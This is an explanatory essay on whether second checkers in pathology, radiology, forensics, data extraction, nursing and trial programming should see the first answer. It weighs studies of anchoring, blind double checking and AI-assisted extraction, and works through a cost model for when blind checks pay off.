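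Recorded answers also let a service calculate what a second opinion is worth. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this value as the best result a rational person could get from both sets of answers, minus the best result from one set alone. For the two checkers described earlier, who were right on 80% and 70% of yes-or-no cases, the weaker one's verdict alone has a value of zero, because the rational choice is always to follow the stronger. Recording confidence as well can make her answers useful. If she is nearly certain on one case in ten and right on 95% of those, following her on them would raise accuracy from 80% to 81.5%.

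### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, psychologists measure how far a person moves towards someone else's answer with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees a program's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight she gave the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Yes-or-no answers have no midpoint, so the nearest equivalent is the share of disagreements in which people switch to the advised answer.

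If a person's errors are independent of an adviser's, the best weight to put on the advice is e1² / (e1² + e2²), where e1 is the typical size of the person's errors and e2 that of the adviser's. The weight is 0.5 if the two are equally good. A pathologist who is typically off by 15 points should give a weight of 0.69 to a program that is typically off by 10, which means moving 69% of the way toward its estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people usually moved less than they should, about 30% of the way on average.

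Their own participants, 28 pathology staff who were nearly all pathologists, moved further. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, a figure laboratories need because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample holds too few tumour cells. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with a program's estimate on the screen. On average, their second answers lay about half-way between their first answers and the program's (0.51 on a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1).

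Participants moved their answers towards the program's estimate whether or not that made the answers more accurate, but they moved further when it did. In a statistical model of the answers, the program's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the person's first answer, and 0.30 when it was further away. A ten-second countdown on half the images raised the average shift from 0.48 to 0.54.

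The program reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. It did less well on the practical question of whether a sample has the 25% of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. Among the answers that crossed this threshold to match the program, 38 went from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

The half-way figure probably overstates the program's influence, because nobody judged the images twice without it. Suppose the true value is 60%, a pathologist first guesses 40%, and she would have guessed 50% on a second look without the program. If the program's estimate is 60%, she appears to have given it a weight of 0.5 even if she ignored it. The same problem exaggerates people's skill at telling good advice from bad, since the program was closer to the truth mostly where the first guess was poor and a second look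 would have corrected it anyway. The dermatopathology trial avoided this by having doctors reread some cases with no other opinion. The pathology staff could also see the program's estimate throughout the second reading, so the study provides little evidence about what people do when they have just committed to an answer.

### AI first or person first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI program's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the program's and could revise their own. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a separate group of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

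| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that readers marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Readers who judged first agreed with the program less, whether it was right or wrong, so the two designs were about equally accurate. If the second column is treated as blind reading, the third and fourth rows give an *a* of only about 0.06, where *a* is the share of catchable errors that readers miss because they can see the answer. With so few readers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

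The readers who judged first hardly used the program afterwards. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers the program disagreed with. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the program, and they rated the program as less useful.

Some of this stubbornness was justified. The study's averages imply that when readers rejected a finding the program had flagged, the finding was absent at least two-thirds of the time. When readers marked a finding the program had not flagged, it was absent at least four-fifths of the time. The program's advice was therefore most useful when it had not flagged something a reader thought she saw, but readers acted on that advice least. They adopted 47 of roughly 450 flags they had first rejected, and dropped 18 of roughly 770 findings the program had not flagged. (These are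 estimates from rounded figures.) The screen may have contributed, since it put a red triangle beside each flagged finding and nothing beside the rest.

People have reasons to keep their first answer. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Kirkebøen and others in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversing had improved the results. In the German screening study, by contrast, radiologists changed their answer after more than a quarter of the alerts. Those alerts appeared only on highly suspicious cases and marked the suspicious area, and changing an answer only sent the woman to a consensus conference. A rare, specific alert seems more likely to persuade than 33 verdicts at once.

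Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments with members of the public gave mixed results. Green and Chen found that people predicted slightly better when they had to make their own prediction first. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who did this relied less on wrong advice. An earlier experiment by Fogliato and others found no difference.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied the order of two sources of advice. They asked 278 people to rate four products on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description. People rated the products again after an AI summary of customer reviews and after four actual reviews, in one order or the other. The summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

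The experiment measured opinions about things like dog leashes and cameras, which have no correct answer, and the researchers had rewritten the summaries to be either favourable or unfavourable throughout. It therefore can't show that seeing AI output later makes decisions more accurate. In about 28% of cases, the summary changed people's opinions more than the reviews had, yet they ranked the reviews as more helpful. This suggests that asking checkers what influenced them is a poor substitute for recording their provisional answers.

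### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed a related method, linear sequential unmasking, that controls when an examiner sees the suspect's material. A fingerprint examiner first studies only the mark from the crime scene, writes down its features and how confident she is in them, and only then sees the suspect's print. The letter *Sequential Unmasking* (2008) had proposed a version for DNA evidence. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) added limits on how far examiners may change their first analysis after they see the suspect's material.

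An examiner who could change anything could slip back into finding the suspect's features in a blurred mark, but one who could change nothing would have to ignore a real ridge that she noticed only when she knew where to look. If she records each later change, as FBI examiners now do on a second photograph, a reviewer can judge whether the new feature is really there.

Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, turned the method into a general rule for expert decisions, including those that involve no comparison. The expert starts with the evidence itself and takes the rest in an order that depends on how strongly each item could bias her, how objective it is and how relevant it is. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a forensic pathologist who examines the body first, and *Biased and Biasing* gives that of a detective who watches camera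 recordings before reading eyewitness statements. By these criteria, a colleague's conclusion should come late, because it is highly biasing and less objective than the prints.

The criteria can conflict. A DNA result that points to a suspect is objective and relevant, but it could also bias a detective more than anything else in the file. Whoever weighs the criteria has to see the information first, so the job suits a case manager who won't judge the evidence. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) published a worksheet for casework in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, and they expect the method to make decisions more repeatable and transparent.

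Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, give some support to the idea that evidence should come first. They asked 289 people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, and showed them a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after some background information. On average, estimates covered 51% of the distance from the misleading number to the truth when the number came first, and 68% when the background information did. The number may still have influenced the second group, but this is hard to tell without a group that saw no number. Their reported effect size (0.52 standard deviations) also doesn't match their averages, which imply about 0.8.

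There is still little evidence from working experts. Stephens and Neal (2026), in *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, plan to have about 600 licensed evaluators use the digital toolkit on mock cases. They will study which information the evaluators put first and how easy the toolkit is to use. Those results would not show whether the evaluators reach more accurate conclusions.

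### How the first answer leaks

All these designs depend on hiding the other answer until the reader has judged, but in routine work readers can see it too early. The simplest way this happens is through a setting that the reader controls. English second readers can turn the blind setting off during a session, and Scottish ones could look up the first opinion at any time. A service can instead require the software to hide the first answer until the second reader has entered hers. Readers will probably mind this less than permanent blinding, because they will see the first answer a few seconds later.

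The first decision is harder to hide on paper. A form that travels with the images may include the first reader's opinion, and a photograph may show an examiner's pen marks. Software that masks the word "recall" also has to mask the shared entry where English readers give their reasons for recalling someone.

The selection of cases can also reveal the first reader's decision, as when a service double-reads only the potential recalls. Suppose a first reader recalls 50 of 1,000 women. If the service sends those 50 for a second reading together with 150 picked at random from the 950 not recalled, only one case in four is a recall, and the second reader could also find about a sixth of the cancers the first reader missed. If she reads all 1,000, she can't infer the first decision from the fact that a case was sent to her.

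Hiding only part of the other answer still reveals some of it, though less obviously. The software in the German study held back its alerts but showed a "normal" label on about 60% of examinations. A radiologist who opened an unlabelled examination therefore knew that the program had not labelled it normal. Nearly all the cancers that radiologists found were in the unlabelled group, so a woman in that group was about two and a half times as likely to have cancer as the average woman screened.

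Commit-then-reveal can also fail when a busy reader enters any answer just to unlock the next screen. In the veterinary experiment, every finding was set to "no" by default, so a reader could have committed to a clean X-ray without looking at it. Those radiologists evidently didn't do this, since they marked about as many findings as their colleagues. A service could watch for the habit by checking whether a reader's provisional answers are nearly all normal while her final answers match the first reader's.

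## What blind checking costs and when visible review does as well

Commit-then-reveal doesn't save the second checker any work, because she still has to judge every case from the beginning. Visible review can save a lot of work, and in some tasks it catches nearly as many errors.

### The case for starting from an existing answer

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. A researcher may have to read a whole article to find how many patients in a drug trial had a stroke. If a colleague has already written down 14 and noted that it comes from a table on page 7, the researcher can go straight to that table.

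Reading a colleague's work can also expose a fault that a second answer would not reveal. Suppose two programmers separately calculate the average length of treatment in a trial, and both get 41 days. One program ignores patients who have no recorded end date, but the results match because every patient has one so far. By the final analysis some end dates are missing, and the faulty program gives the wrong average. A colleague who read the code could have spotted the fault in advance and explained it to the programmer.

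Beginners benefit most from such explanations. CHIBE's *Collaborative Code Review* (2026), a proposal from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that many academic projects leave the lead analyst to check their own work. It calls for an independent analyst to review the code, both to find errors and to improve everyone's coding. A blind second analyst would show the first analyst only that their numbers differed.

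Visible review also produces fewer disputes, so a service pays for less arbitration. The Dutch mammogram readers had nearly 60% fewer disputes when review was visible. A visible comment can also remind the next checker of a kind of fault she would otherwise neglect, as the comment about null checks did in code review.

### Typing the same numbers twice

Typing data from paper forms into a computer is a simple test of blind and visible checks, because every entry has one right answer. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 sheets of data using one of three methods. In single entry, nobody checks the data. In visual checking, a person compares the typed figures with the paper. In double entry, the data are typed twice and the two versions are compared. Even if the same person types both, the second version is copied from the paper,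 not the first version, so the check is close to blind.

Students who checked visually left about 30 times as many errors as students who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than students who never checked. If visual checking removed no errors, then double entry removed about 97% of the errors, and *a*, the share of catchable errors missed because the checker could see the first answer, was close to 1.

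Because of these errors, 66% of the visual checkers got the wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. Some values were wrong by more than 0.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

Data entry suits blind checking unusually well. Typing slips are mostly random, so two entries rarely have the same wrong digit in the same place. A computer can compare the entries with almost no effort, and a glance at the paper original usually settles a mismatch. The second entry takes little more time than the first, and a careful visual check takes time too.

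### Extracting data for systematic reviews

A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a question. To do this, researchers extract facts from each article, such as the number of patients in each group and how many had a side effect. In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, Mathes and colleagues (2017) found error rates of up to 50% in this step. They found only one study that compared ways for reviewers to extract the data, and they called the evidence behind the established extraction standards weak.

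*Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Li, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 26 pairs of researchers. One member of each pair had written at least three published reviews and the other was less experienced. Each pair extracted data from six articles, using each of three methods on two of them. In the first method, ordinary verification, the less experienced researcher extracted the data and the more experienced one checked it, changing entries or discussing them. The second method added software that linked each entry to its place in the article. In the third, the two researchers extracted the data separately, compared their answers and discussed the differences. Two experienced reviewers prepared the answer key used to identify errors.

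| | One extractor, then a verifier | The same, with linking software | Two separate extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items wrong or missing | 16% | 17% | 15% |
| Time per article, compared with two separate extractors | 66 minutes less | 46 minutes less | |

These final results come from *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), except the 66 minutes, which follow from its other two time differences. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy* (Saldanha, Smith and colleagues) reports a median of 121 items per article, so a difference of one percentage point is about 1.2 errors per article. Separate extraction therefore took almost an hour longer for each error it prevented. The final report concludes that separate extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

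Visible review did much better here than in data entry, and the design probably helped. The more experienced person always did the checking, which makes deference least likely, and she could discuss doubtful entries with the person who had made them. Many of the errors may also have been ones that people working separately can't catch. Two people working apart still got 15% of the items wrong, so they must often have made the same mistake or settled a disagreement wrongly.

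An earlier pilot study, *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, had results more favorable to separate extraction. It uses "single extraction" to mean one extractor followed by a verifier. This method left more errors than two separate extractions (a relative difference of 21.7%) but took 36% less time. For most outcomes, the choice of method made no substantial difference to the estimated treatment effect.

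*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many errors can remain after two people extract the same data. In the study, 100 people extracted side-effect counts from trials and then cross-checked their work. Cross-checking reduced the share of trials with errors in their data by only about a third, from about 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for other trials. Tang and colleagues suggest a third extraction, which would help with careless slips but would do little if most extractors misread the same confusing table.

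### When AI extracts the data first

Researchers now often have a language model fill in the form and a person check it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested this method alongside the usual human-only process in six systematic reviews. The AI was one of three early versions of Anthropic's Claude. Across 9,341 items, 9.0% were wrong with AI assistance and 11.0% without it. Major errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%), and AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per article.

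The study didn't randomise the work, and no group had a person and an AI extract data separately before their results were compared. Its figures suggest that such a comparison would leave about 34 differences to settle per article, since the two finished sets of data agreed on 77.2% of items. Errors can account for at most 20 (9.0 + 11.0) of the 22.8 percentage points of disagreement. At least 12% of the differences were therefore between two acceptable answers, and settling them would not have improved the data.

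Seeing an AI's answer can also make people more thorough, despite the risk of anchoring, and it helps a great deal when the main risk is missing the information altogether. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, people who reviewed medical records with values already filled in did better than people working alone, especially on inconspicuous facts such as a family history of cancer. The researchers suggest that a person searching many notes under time pressure may overlook such a fact or stop at the first plausible value. Missed items were also the most common errors in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, both with and without AI.

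The benefit of seeing the first answers depends on how good they are. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was on average 73% accurate and got no study entirely right. A quarter of the cost figures were wrong. A verifier has to redo much of this work, and may miss more errors if she trusts the tool.

*Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that would settle most of this, with publication planned for 2026. One group would check an AI's extractions, and a group twice the size would do human double extraction. Both groups would work on the same ten trials.

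### Checking medicines on the ward

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order and compares the result with the prepared dose before reviewing her colleague's check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that when Westbrook and colleagues observed hospital staff, nurses did the required double check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning that the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and primed checks did not significantly reduce errors.

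These observations include too few independent checks to show how much better an independent check would be. Other research has the same problem. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a review that found too little evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one, partly because most studies did not establish how independent the checks were.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing staff on children's wards, describes why checks become primed. Nurses lacked the time and colleagues to do independent checks, and many thought them superfluous for familiar drugs. One nurse said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is sensible if somebody checked Wednesday's dose properly, but otherwise any error in it passes through every later check.

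*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 double checks. If each check took the second nurse two minutes (an invented figure), preventing one error would take about 39 hours of nursing time. That would be a poor use of time for vitamin tablets but may be well worth it for chemotherapy.

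### Writing a trial's analysis twice

Drug companies commonly have two programmers write the analysis of a clinical trial separately and then compare the results. In *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation for Analysis Results*, Zheng estimates how many errors this comparison would miss. The model divides a program into small steps and treats an error as undetectable if both programmers make a mistake in the same step. If a program has 6,000 steps and each programmer independently gets 1% of them wrong, the comparison reveals about 119 mistakes on average and misses fewer than one.

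Knight and Leveson found that programmers don't err independently. Zheng says, without giving data, that most undetectable errors come from the choice of algorithm and from conventions for handling data, both of which the programmers take from the same trial documents. If the statistical analysis plan is ambiguous, both programmers may misread it in the same way.

The model also implies that, for a given total number of mistakes, more go undetected when the two programmers make equally many. Zheng uses this result to explain why similar programmers miss more errors together. But two equally error-prone programmers can make entirely different mistakes, and the model has no term for the covariance between their errors.

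Double programming doesn't involve reading the code, so a code review can add to it. Zheng's remedy is for the second programmer to study the trial documents independently instead of learning from the first how the trial works. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025) argue that companies don't have to program everything twice, because the US Food and Drug Administration requires them to validate their results but doesn't say how. Sabat Stofsel heads a company in this field and has an interest in the conclusion.

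### A rule for when the extra work pays

Blind checking is worth its extra cost over visible review if

p1 × (s_blind − s_visible) × L > c + d × k.

The left side is the benefit per case, the product of the chance that the first decision is wrong (p1), the extra share of wrong decisions that a blind check corrects (s_blind − s_visible), and the loss when an error gets through (L). The right side is the extra checking time per case (c) plus the cost of extra disputes, which is their number per case (d) times the cost of settling each one (k).

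If visible review catches as many errors as a blind check, the left side is zero and blind checking is never worthwhile. The two methods were nearly equal in the trial with 26 pairs, and separate extraction was worthwhile only if avoiding an error was worth almost an hour of a researcher's time. For a false fingerprint match, L can include years of somebody's life in prison, so a blind check may be worthwhile even when errors are very rare. The remaining terms are hard to know without measuring them, as the US Army's laboratory set out to do.

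Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research unit records 10,000 figures from patients' charts. The first person gets 10% wrong of the 1,000 that need judgement, such as whether a symptom counts as a side effect, and 1% wrong of the 9,000 that are routine, such as dates and weights. A visible check takes 2 minutes and corrects half the errors, while a blind check takes 6 minutes and corrects 80%. Visible checkers needlessly dispute 1% of the correct figures and blind checkers 4%. Each dispute takes 15 minutes to settle, always correctly, and each error that gets through takes up 10 hours of the unit's time.

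For a figure that needs judgement, a blind check saves 0.10 × 0.3 × 600, or 18 minutes, on average, and adds just under 5 minutes of checking and disputes. For a routine figure, it saves only 1.8 minutes and adds about 4.5. With these numbers, a blind check saves time overall once the first person is wrong on more than about 2.5% of figures.

| What the unit checks blind (it checks the rest visibly) | Hours of checking and arbitration | Errors that get through | Total cost in hours, at 10 per error |
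|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 382 | 95 | 1,332 |
| Everything | 1,136 | 38 | 1,516 |
| A random tenth | 457 | 89 | 1,350 |
| The 1,000 that need judgement | 462 | 65 | 1,112 |

Checking everything blind catches the most errors but takes the most time. The best choice depends on L, the hours lost to an error. The unit should check everything visibly if L is below 2.7 hours, only the difficult figures blind if L is between 2.7 and about 25 hours, and everything blind if L is higher.

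### Checking a sample or only the risky cases

In the table, blind-checking a random tenth prevents only about six more errors than visible review, but it also lets the unit compare how many errors the two kinds of check find in the same work. Nobody knows p1 or the share of errors that each check corrects until somebody measures them. In the example, the blind checks would find about 15 errors per 1,000 figures and the visible checks between 9 and 10. Chance could easily move the 15 up or down by four, so the unit would need several such samples before it could trust the difference.

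*Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns* describes a trial for newborns with opioid withdrawal in which the data centre randomly picks about one chart in ten from each hospital. Somebody who is not collecting the trial's data at the time extracts the most important items again, and the data centre lists the discrepancies. The staff then meet to work out which entry was wrong and how to prevent a repeat. If people know in advance which charts will be checked, they may take more care with those, so the selection should come after the first person has finished.

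Full checking can add little when errors are rare. *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles* summarises a study by Andersen and colleagues (2014) of more than three million data values from three clinical trials. Checking every value against the patients' records reduced the error rate only marginally compared with checking some of them.

Selecting risky cases for blind checking works only if the unit can recognise them. If the 1,000 "difficult" figures in the example were no more error-prone than the rest, checking them blind would do no better than checking a random tenth. The selection should also use features that exist before the first decision, such as the kind of drug or the type of figure, so that receiving a case doesn't tell the second checker what the first one thought.

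*Determining a risk proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble et al., 2023) applies this idea to clinical trials. It sorts programs by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, and proposes a way of checking each category. *ARISMA* (2026), a guideline for AI-assisted reviews, likewise lets AI fill in the forms but requires a person to check every number used in the review's calculations against the source. This check is most important for averages and standard deviations, since some AI models got as few as 24% of them right in one evaluation the guideline cites.

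*Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian units. Units where a second nurse checked only high-alert drugs during preparation, meaning those that do most harm when something goes wrong, had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that checked every drug. But units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked every drug, which would be strange if the checks explained the difference. The units that adopted checks for high-alert drugs may be those that had more errors or reported them more faithfully.

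Software can also choose the cases by looking for disagreement. *EviSearch* (2026) has several AI agents extract data from reports of clinical trials and sends a person only the entries on which they disagree. AI makes this kind of separate extraction less work. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI tools that might replace one of two human extractors. Both reached about 90% on measures of accuracy against data that people had extracted twice. But if all the agents get an entry wrong in the same way, nobody looks at it. EviSearch reduces this risk by having another program confirm each value on the page it came from, but that program can misread the page in the same way. A person could check a random sample of the agreed entries without seeing the agents' answers to estimate how many shared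 errors get through.
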